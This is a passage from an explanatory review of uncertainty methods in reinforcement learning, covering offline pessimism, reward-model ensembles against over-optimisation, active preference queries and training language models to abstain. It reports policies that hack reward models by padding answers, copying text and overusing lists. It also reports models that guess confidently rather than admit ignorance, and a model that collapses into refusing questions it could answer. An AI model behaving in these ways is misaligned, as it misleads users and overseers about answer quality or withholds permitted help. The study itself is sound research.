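The test was a small artificial game in which four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. If a share ρ of them take the risk, all four fall into a trap with probability 0.6ρ. If they avoid the trap, their average reward rises with ρ. The researchers then raised the probability of the trap to (0.6 + shift) × ρ.

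Suppose the average reward for avoiding the trap is equal to ρ. If all four agents take the risk, their expected reward is 0.4 without a shift, but it drops to 0 with a shift of 0.4 because the trap becomes certain. If two of them take the risk, they expect 0.35 without the shift and 0.25 with it. A little caution costs them 0.05 in normal conditions and saves 0.25 in the dangerous ones. The trained agents' average returns followed much the same pattern:

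| Margin in training | Return without a shift | Return with a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 |

A margin of 0.2 raised the return almost sevenfold under the shift and lowered it by about 8% without the shift. Larger margins made little further difference. These averages come from only three training runs and the results varied widely, so the 8% drop is uncertain. In a related experiment, agents with a margin of 0.3 did better than agents with no margin once the shift exceeded about 0.1.

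The margin worked well here partly because the designers knew what would change. They prepared the agents for worse odds of outcomes the agents had already seen, and the test worsened those odds. The method does not cover outcomes that never occur in training, since agents that learn only from experience have no data about them. An uncertainty signal might still rise when something new appears.

### The price of pessimism

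If action B from the first example really is worth 12, an offline agent with λ = 1 loses 2 every time it chooses A, and it never finds out. The agent is most likely to make this mistake with good actions that are rare in the record. A treatment that doctors seldom used might be the best one for some patients, but the agent's estimates of its value will vary widely, so the agent will learn to avoid it. A longer record will not help if doctors keep avoiding the treatment too.

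Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied MOPO's penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using a learned simulator with an ensemble of five predictors. The results depended heavily on λ, and a value between 0.5 and 2 worked best. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the simulator but failed on the real dynamics, where the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or above, the policies became overly cautious because they stayed so close to familiar movements.

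This is a problem for anyone who cannot test a policy before using it. The policies with too small a penalty did very well in the simulator, so a developer who chose λ by simulated reward would have picked one that fell over. Li, Krause and Hutter could compare the policies on the real dynamics, but offline learning is most attractive where such tests are risky. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes a related failure, in which MOPO often cannot match an expert even when the data include the expert's own decisions.

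A poor uncertainty estimate can also penalise the wrong actions. Suppose action C gives a reward of either 0 or 24 with equal probability, and the record contains 10,000 examples of it. The rewards have a spread of 12, but their average, also 12, is known to within about 0.12. With λ = 1, a penalty based on epistemic uncertainty would lower C's score from 12 to about 11.9, while a penalty based on the spread of outcomes would lower it to 0, although there is almost nothing left to learn about C's average reward.

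The distinction matters for MOPO because Yu and colleagues based their penalty on the variance that the learned model predicts, which can include chance in the world. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the penalty in such methods as typically epistemic and based on ensemble disagreement. Li, Krause and Hutter use disagreement, which in their tests rose with the simulator's errors as predictions extended further into the future, while the estimate of chance stayed low. But a penalty based on disagreement can be too small where the policy exploits an error that all five predictors share.

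An agent that can start acting again can recover some of what it lost through pessimism. In *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) first train an agent on a fixed record and then let it practise in the real environment. In the second stage, they use epistemic uncertainty to decide when the agent should try something new, much as the KWIK agent tried the path whose cost it could not work out. If B is worth 12, such an agent can discover this, provided a bad first attempt does no lasting harm.

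## Reward models that report their own doubt

Offline agents have recorded rewards to learn from, but nobody can write a formula that scores a helpful answer or a good summary. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead collect human judgements, train a *reward model* to predict them, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF itself creates a distribution shift, because training makes the language model's answers less like the ones people judged, and the reward model must still score them.

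### From comparisons to rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach for Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. The reward model assigns a reward to each moment. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

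e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

If two options have total rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the human choices. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

People normally kept comparing new clips while the agent learned. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

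*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises the predicted reward but lowers the true one. Asking people to judge every output would be too expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model compares pairs of answers, smaller "proxy" reward models learn from those comparisons, and a language model trains against a proxy. The gold model then scores the language model's answers. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises with the square root of the language model's distance from its starting point, then declines. Larger proxies and more comparisons help, but the gold score still declines.

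The usual precaution is to penalise that distance. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. If training has raised an answer's probability from 1% to 10% and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the KL distance that LEEP used to compare policies. The KL penalty slows every change, including those that the reward model correctly rewards.

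### Lowering the reward when models disagree

An ensemble of reward models offers a more selective precaution. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Here is an example with five reward models and λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
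|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |

Training on the mean favours B because one model greatly overrates it. The other two rules favour A.

The policy in their experiments was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. The five proxies, usually with 44 million parameters each, learned from the same 46,000 prompts. They differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at least that much.

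The first test used *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation even with 12,500 answers per prompt, but taking the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

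When they trained the policy with PPO instead, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up much worse.

### Holding back only the doubtful changes

The mathematics of the KL penalty suggests why the smaller weight was enough. The best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

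starting probability × e^(reward/β).

Suppose two answers start at 50% each and the reward model scores the first 2 points higher. With β = 1, training raises the first answer to 88%. With β = 4, training raises it to only 62%. The higher β also limits good changes on every other prompt. If several reward models disagree about the first answer, a developer can keep β at 1 and subtract 1.5 points from that answer's score for uncertainty. The first answer then reaches 62%, but training can still change answers on which the models agree as much as before.

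*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) gives the two penalties separate weights:

reward − β₁ × KL distance − β₂ × uncertainty.

The paper also points out that the KL penalty can reward a poor answer when training samples one that the policy has already made less likely. If the answer's probability has fallen from 2% to 1%, the log ratio is −0.69, so the penalty becomes a small bonus. An uncertainty penalty can still lower the answer's reward.

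However, accounting for uncertainty doesn't automatically make a policy cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that one standard Bayesian treatment replaces an uncertain reward r with β ln E[e^(r/β)]. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and β is 1, this gives 1.43, which is higher than the average of 1. Training would therefore push the policy toward answers that the reward model is unsure about. To avoid this, the developer has to choose the pessimistic version, −β ln E[e^(−r/β)], which reverses both signs and gives 0.57 in this example.

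### Errors that every member shares

In Coste's experiments, the gold model is a neural network trained on human preferences. If it overrates long answers as the proxies do, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear to improve. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained their reward models on human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion.

Researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined the models' starting values and which text they saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task at each size. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models agreed with human choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But despite this similar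 accuracy on familiar comparisons, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

The researchers built ensembles of five. In one kind, the members came from different pretraining runs. In the other, they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste's did. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy. In best-of-n sampling, the figures for the largest reward models were:

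- 85.3% with a single reward model
- 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining
- 90% with an ensemble from different pretraining runs

These ensembles averaged the scores. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference, and the mean usually performed best or close to it. So most of the benefit seems to have come from averaging out individual models' errors, which improves the reward estimate without penalising disagreement. Coste's noisy-label experiments are still the better evidence for the penalty.

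In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs, where it occurred only at the smallest size. Scores from a separate language model that had not seen the preference data showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model's scores did.

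The researchers also found five kinds of bad behaviour that the ensembles did not prevent. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training against individual members produced the same tendencies, so there was little disagreement between members to penalise.

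The models in an ensemble can also produce very different scores while predicting the same human choices, because comparisons determine only the difference between two scores. One model might give two answers 3 and 1, while another gives them 103 and 101. Their predictions are the same, but their scores are 100 points apart and the lowest score always comes from the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty in reward-model training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero, so that the models use comparable scales.

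### Choosing answers or changing the model

Both studies also tested the uncertainty signal at run time, using best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules in Coste's experiments prevented over-optimisation at run time but not in training. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise saw scores fall mainly after reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling is probably safer because it can choose only answers the original model might have written. Its KL distance from that model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for 64 answers and 8.4 for 12,500. Some of Coste's PPO runs exceeded 150, although Coste measured distance differently. Training can therefore take the policy much further from the answers people judged, and the ensemble is least reliable far from those answers.

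But a system that writes 64 answers and discards 63 uses much more compute than a trained policy, which needs to write only one. These results support changing the training when developers need to save compute or want improvements that the original model would almost never produce. They do not show that training uses the uncertainty signal more safely.

### Cheaper signals and different kinds of doubt

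Training several large reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one model three output layers, or "heads", and compared it with three separate reward models. Both reduced over-optimisation and reached similar gold scores. The shared model needs much less compute, but its heads all use the same internal representation, and the results from *Helping or Herding?* suggest that they will therefore share more errors than separate models would.

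Other methods train one reward model to output a range of possible rewards. Zhang and colleagues distinguish models whose range represents ambiguity in human preferences (aleatoric uncertainty) from Bayesian models, whose range represents uncertainty about what the reward model has learned (epistemic uncertainty). If half of readers love a poem and half dislike it, penalising that disagreement would steer the language model towards bland poems, even if the reward model predicted readers' reactions perfectly.

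Recent methods penalise different kinds of doubt. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward when models or three simulated annotators disagree, so a poem that divides opinion would lose reward. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) estimates uncertainty by comparing the reward range for each new answer with stored ranges for recent answers, and lowers the reward when uncertainty is high.

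*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead uses conformal prediction, which doesn't require an ensemble, to give each answer an uncertainty estimate with a coverage guarantee. But policy training keeps producing unfamiliar answers, and the guarantee may not hold for them, as with the robot help triggers in *INSIGHT*.

### Letting disagreement choose the questions

A penalty steers the policy away from doubtful answers without checking whether they are good. Developers can instead ask people to judge them. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they planned to show people, had three reward models predict which clip in each pair a person would prefer, and chose the pairs on which the models disagreed most. The disagreement is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that picks the first clip, so a two-to-one split scores 0.22 and a unanimous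 vote scores 0.

In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the answers. Disagreement can be a poor guide to that value. For example, three models may disagree about two almost identical clips, and the answer would improve them little.

Later results in simulated control tasks were more favourable. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement in all its experiments because it had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison.

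### Asking about things that have not happened

All these methods choose among clips the agent has already produced. If an agent never goes near a trap, no clip will show one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, addressed this with an algorithm called ReQueST, which invents situations for people to judge:

1. Collect examples of behaviour, and train a model that can generate situations and predict what follows from an action.
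2. Generate four kinds of hypothetical behaviour: the kind on which the reward models disagree most, the kind with the highest predicted reward, the kind with the lowest, and the kind least like the examples people have already labelled.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the ensemble of reward models on all the labels, and repeat from step 2.
5. When the person is satisfied with the reward model, let an agent plan its actions to maximise the predicted reward.

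In step 2, the algorithm maximises

J(τ) + λ ln p(τ),

where τ is a sequence of situations and actions, J scores it on one of the four criteria, and p is its probability under the generative model. A high λ keeps the questions realistic. A low λ allows stranger questions that may be more informative but harder for a person to judge.

The disagreement score measures how far each reward model's probabilities are from the ensemble's average. Suppose two of four models assign a 100% probability to a position being unsafe, and the other two assign 100% to it being neutral. The average is 50% for each label, and the disagreement is ln 2, or about 0.69. If all four models assign 50% to each label, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. The algorithm therefore selects the first position for labeling, because the label would show which models are wrong.

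Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users who knew the correct labels. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right, near the trap. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. In two comparison methods, the users labelled only behaviour from the training environment. The reward models trained this way identified no unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

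The test, which the researchers described as a sanity check, favoured ReQueST because they had supplied the rules of movement and let it query any position on the map. In another task, a classifier started with labels for the digits 5 to 9 and then had to recognise 0 to 4. ReQueST again did better than a method that queried only training images, but the researchers had already trained its generative model on unlabelled images of all ten digits. When the tests used the original starting conditions, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. Its advantage in these two tasks therefore came from querying the conditions that would change.

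Comparing ReQueST with random questions from the same generative model shows the effect of choosing questions, separate from the effect of generating them. ReQueST learned faster than random questioning in the digit and navigation tasks, and scored significantly higher in a car-racing game. Removing the questions chosen for disagreement between reward models hurt performance on digits and navigation. In car racing, removing the questions chosen for low predicted rewards hurt most, because they supplied examples of driving off the road.

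Reddy and colleagues did not test an agent that stopped when its reward models disagreed. Such a rule would fail wherever the models agreed on a wrong prediction. Early in the navigation task, the reward model wrongly predicted that positions beyond the goal, up and to the right, were good. The questions about high predicted rewards exposed this mistake, and could have done so even if all the models in the ensemble had agreed.

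### Choosing comparisons for language models

For language models, *CoAct* (2026) describes a common two-stage method. It first selects the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then generates pairs of answers and requests labels for the pairs where it is least clear which answer is better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared a similar method with random selection, using equal numbers of labels, and found that random selection was hard to beat. This may be because a modern language model's own answers already supply varied and relevant comparisons, so a random selection contains plenty to learn from. Random selection also performed strongly in Hofman and colleagues' tests of image classifiers.

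Researchers are still developing better selection methods. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the number of labels needed, and the bound depends on how hard the set of preferences is to learn. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) places several small reward heads on a frozen language model and uses their spread to set upper and lower bounds on each reward. Retraining therefore takes little compute, but every head depends on the same frozen representation. If that representation does not distinguish a careful answer from a fluent mistake, the heads may all give the mistake a high score.

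Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train language models to find comparisons worth asking about. One model writes an answer, and a second sees it and writes an alternative that makes the reward models disagree as much as possible about which is better. The first learns to write answers for which such an alternative is hard to find. In small experiments with a simulated judge, the trained models produced more comparisons that both caused high disagreement and reversed the judge's preference. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may agree on a wrong answer, and a search for disagreement will tend to miss those cases.

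Disagreement between reward models is most useful where the human comparisons leave a question open and the models have learned different answers, and least useful where a bias in the comparisons, or a common pretrained model, leads them all to the same mistake. For example, raters slightly preferred summaries that copied from the original post, and reinforcement learning turned that preference into heavy copying. More reward models trained on the same comparisons would probably learn the same preference.

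Developers can look for such mistakes by showing people the current policy's answers that the reward models score highly, whether or not the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues also recommend measuring how far an answer is from the human comparisons. If that measure took length into account, a summary twice as long as any that people judged would count as unfamiliar even if every reward model scored it highly.

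## Language models rewarded for declining to answer

Developers need a reward model only when no program can check an answer. For a maths problem or a factual question, a program can compare a language model's answer with the correct one, and the developers set the points for each outcome. They usually give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer.

### Why guessing pays

When only a right answer earns a point, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it says "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that declining is never the best choice under such scoring, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, might give fewer points for declining than for a passable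 answer with invented details.

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate*, which explains the paper to general readers, compares the problem to a multiple-choice test. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three different answers, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

Later training can damage an uncertainty signal that a model already had. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison of GPT-4, a 2023 model, before and after reinforcement learning. The probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before and less so afterwards.

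### Training that removes refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how rewarding a model only for right answers affects its refusals. They trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions.

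Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across three sets of unanswerable questions, none of the four trained models refused more than 16%, and most refused about 1% or less.

In one example, someone erases one number from a row of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers started at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that information, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model with the usual training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

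Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the models a point for declining them. Three of the models now refused 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The smallest refused only 4%, and learned to refuse reliably only when at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. The extra refusals lowered accuracy on problems from a 2023 competition by 3 to 10 percentage points, although most of the other losses were 5 points or less. Some of these losses may come from errors in the new data, because another language model wrote the unanswerable problems and a manual check suggested that about one in eight still had an answer.

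These problems are convenient for training because a developer can label them in advance. Questions that have an answer the model doesn't know are harder to label, because the label depends on the model. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method that uses supervised examples instead of rewards, first tests a model on the training questions, then trains it to express uncertainty about those it got wrong. But the labels describe the model before this training, so they go out of date as its knowledge changes.

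### A penalty for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can avoid such labels by using three rewards: 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −L for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is q, the average score for answering is

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L.

Declining always scores 0, so answering scores higher on average only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). The last column below gives the average score for answering when q is 80%.

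| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

Several entrance exams in India deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks do the same and state the penalty in each question's instructions. Their proposal is about tests, but the same scores can be used as rewards in training. The uncertainty signal is then whatever the model has learned about its own chance of being right, which it shows only by answering or declining.

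*TruthRL* (2025) sets L = 1, so a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. For each question, it samples a group of responses, compares their rewards, and makes the better ones more likely. If one response declines and another is wrong, training favours the one that declines. If only right answers earned points, both would get 0 and training wouldn't favour either. When most of the group is right, declining earns less than the average, so training discourages it. In the experiments, rewarding only right answers soon drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three rewards preserved a meaningful amount.

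In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) let the developer choose L, the penalty for a wrong answer, and call the method Reinforced Hesitation. They suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. They train a separate model for each penalty, and argue that a single model lacks the capacity to handle all of them.

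### Why the size of the penalty may not matter

Changing the reward for declining may have little effect on how often a model answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with three versions of TruthRL, which gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0.5, 0 or −0.5 for declining. Under these rewards, answering earns more points on average than declining when the chance of being right is above 75%, 50% or 25%, respectively. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% of the questions. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the three answer rates were within 5 percentage points of each other.

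The training algorithm may be responsible. TruthRL uses GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four responses decline and two are wrong:

- With L = 1, the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1.
- With L = 9, the rewards are 0, 0, −9 and −9. The average is −4.5 and the standard deviation 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are again 1, 1, −1 and −1.

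The penalty has no effect when a group contains only two different rewards, so it affects the result only in groups that include a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that such groups are rare, and they believe this is why an earlier attempt failed to make one model follow a confidence target stated in the prompt.

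The RLEC method states a target p, such as 0.9, in each training prompt and sets the penalty for a wrong answer at p/(1 − p), so that answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds p. RLEC subtracts the group's average reward from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. As a result, a few wrong answers can dominate training when the target is high, because the penalty is 9 for a target of 0.9 and 99 for a target of 0.99. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − p)^b and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. For a target of 0.9, the rewards for right and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and shrink to 0.1 and −0.9. Since the rewards shrink by the same factor, answering is still the better choice only when the chance of being right exceeds p.

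The model responded to the target. On average over eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 made a 4-billion-parameter model increase the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL or the earlier method barely changed their behaviour. On two sets of competition maths problems, RLEC's behaviour changed smoothly as He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01, even slightly beyond the highest target used in training. At low targets it mostly dropped wrong answers and kept the right ones. A single model can therefore serve many error penalties, contrary to what Mohamadi, Wang and Li had argued, although its 81% accuracy fell short of the 90% target.

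### How a model can learn to refuse everything

Penalties can also work too well. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how a model can stop answering questions that it would get right. The collapse happens in five steps:

1. **Answering everything loses points.** Suppose the model is 95% likely to be right on half of the questions and 10% likely on the rest, and L is 9. Answering scores 0.5 on the easy questions and −8 on the hard ones, for an average of −3.75.
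2. **The hard questions affect the easy ones.** The model's tendency to answer is partly common to all questions, so each penalty on a hard question also makes it less likely to answer an easy one.
3. **The reward loses its influence.** If p is now the chance that the model answers, the effect of the reward on that chance is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.1%.
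4. **The KL penalty weakens too.** Its pull back towards the original model's willingness to answer shrinks by the same factor.
5. **The samples stop differing.** When p is 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight responses contain nothing but refusals. Every reward in such a group is 0, so training has nothing to prefer.

In this example, the best strategy is to answer only the easy questions, for an average of 0.25. A model that refuses everything scores 0, which is much better than −3.75. The training reward therefore rises as the model collapses into refusing everything, and a developer who watches only that number will think training is going well. Some developers discard groups with equal rewards and sample again, but Che and colleagues prove that this does not change the expected effect of the rewards per sampled response.

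Researchers tested the prediction on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 500 questions that it could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control experiment, they removed the rewards on the hard questions, and the model kept answering. All three runs gave the same result.

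A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model began to answer again after about 6,000 more steps, but few developers would wait that long for a model that seemed to have stopped learning.

The researchers built the mix of training questions so that answering everything would lose points, and the model chose between answering and declining with a single word at the start of each response. Ordinary refusals may behave differently because they can come anywhere in a response and take many forms. TruthRL did not collapse, perhaps because its penalty is only 1 and its training questions were easier for the model. But models can also lose points overall on questions that weren't selected for this purpose. On AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark that deducts a point for each wrong answer, at least 33 of the somewhat more than 36 frontier models tested scored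 below zero.

Che and colleagues propose fixing this by removing refusal from training. The model must answer every question and report the probability that it is right, and it is rewarded for both correct answers and accurate probabilities. When the model is used after training, a rule withholds any answer whose probability is below a chosen threshold. With this method, the smaller model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment did not test whether the model could state its confidence in words.

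### Learned refusals against a separate check

The repair suggests that a model may not need to learn to decline. A developer could train it only to answer well, then use a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to show. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They set the confidence threshold so that answers were shown for the same share of questions that each model trained to decline had answered.

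When TruthRL gave a reward of 0 for declining, 26.9% of its answers were wrong on average, compared with 31.3% for the original model with a check based on *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much the meanings of several sampled answers to a question differ. The two methods were about equally good at choosing what to withhold. About 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model had answered wrongly, compared with 85% for the check. TruthRL did better because its training had also improved its answers.

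A fairer comparison is with a model that has had the same amount of training in answering questions. Zhang and colleagues trained one with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so declining scored no better than a wrong answer. They then added a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether its answer is right. The table gives the average percentage of answers that were wrong, with the same share of questions answered in each row. UCPO is a newer method that adjusts the rewards for declining during training.

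| Trained to decline | Error rate | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, 0.5 for declining | 28.1 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, 0 for declining | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, −0.5 for declining | 27.3 | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

The separate check clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, even when it used the original model. Its lead over TruthRL is much less certain. The check's error rate was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons and 1.5 percentage points lower on average, but that average depends on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. The check was ahead by about 5 points on that model, while TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on the other two combined.

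Even if the two approaches performed equally well, the separate check would be more practical, because a developer can change its threshold without retraining the model. However, training for accuracy often made the confidence signals of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, less reliable. The probe stayed more reliable because the researchers fitted it again after training. A developer who kept the old check after improving a model might not get these results.

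Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, ran a similar contest with Qwen3-14B. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold τ. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and a refusal 0, so answering paid only when the chance of being right exceeded τ. They compared four approaches:

- **Prompting.** The original model received the threshold and decided for itself.
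- **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised on 504 questions with these scores as rewards. The researchers tried four variants, with three runs of each.
- **A calibrated filter.** The original model judged whether its own answer was true. The researchers used 500 further questions to turn this judgement into a probability, and showed the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold.
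- **A learned selector.** An added component learned to recognise right answers from 8,000 examples of the model's answers to 2,000 questions. The model that wrote the answers did not change.

All the training questions came from TriviaQA. These are the results on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which the reinforcement-learning runs had practised:

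| Method | Average score | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −0.141 | 79% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning, best variant | 0.009 | 28% | 22% |
| Calibrated filter | 0.024 | 20% | 23% |
| Learned selector | 0.043 | 31% | 15% |
| Always declining | 0 | 0% | – |

Reinforcement learning did much better than prompting, but even its best variant scored lower than the calibrated filter, which left the model unchanged. The selector did best, answering more questions than either and getting fewer of them wrong. It was trained on more questions than the reinforcement-learning runs, though those used more computing time. Terven and colleagues warn that the runs varied too much to show that any of their changes to the reinforcement learning helped. They add that a different training recipe might do better, and TruthRL's results suggest that it could.

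### Questions unlike those in training

The strongest apparent evidence that learned refusals carry over to new subjects comes from the unanswerable maths problems. After training on maths alone, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 1% after the usual training. However, Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on answerable questions only in maths. A model that had learned to refuse everything outside maths would have scored 100% on the factual test, so the result doesn't show whether the model could tell which factual questions it could answer.

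He and colleagues trained RLEC on maths problems and HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. On new HotpotQA questions, the 30-billion-parameter version fell short of the stated target by an average of only 0.9 percentage points. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests knowledge that the model mostly lacked, it fell short by 37 percentage points, as did a comparison model rewarded only for right answers.

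The training still reduced the harm from wrong answers. He and colleagues also scored the models as Terven's group did, averaged over ten targets, so that always declining earns 0. On SimpleQA-Verified, RLEC scored −0.13 and the comparison model −0.31. On AA-Omniscience, RLEC scored −0.02 and the comparison model −0.20. A model that declined every question would have beaten both models on both benchmarks.

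Terven and colleagues tested all their methods on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a dataset of questions people typed into a search engine. The shift from TriviaQA is mild, since both datasets contain short factual questions in English.

| Method | Average score | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
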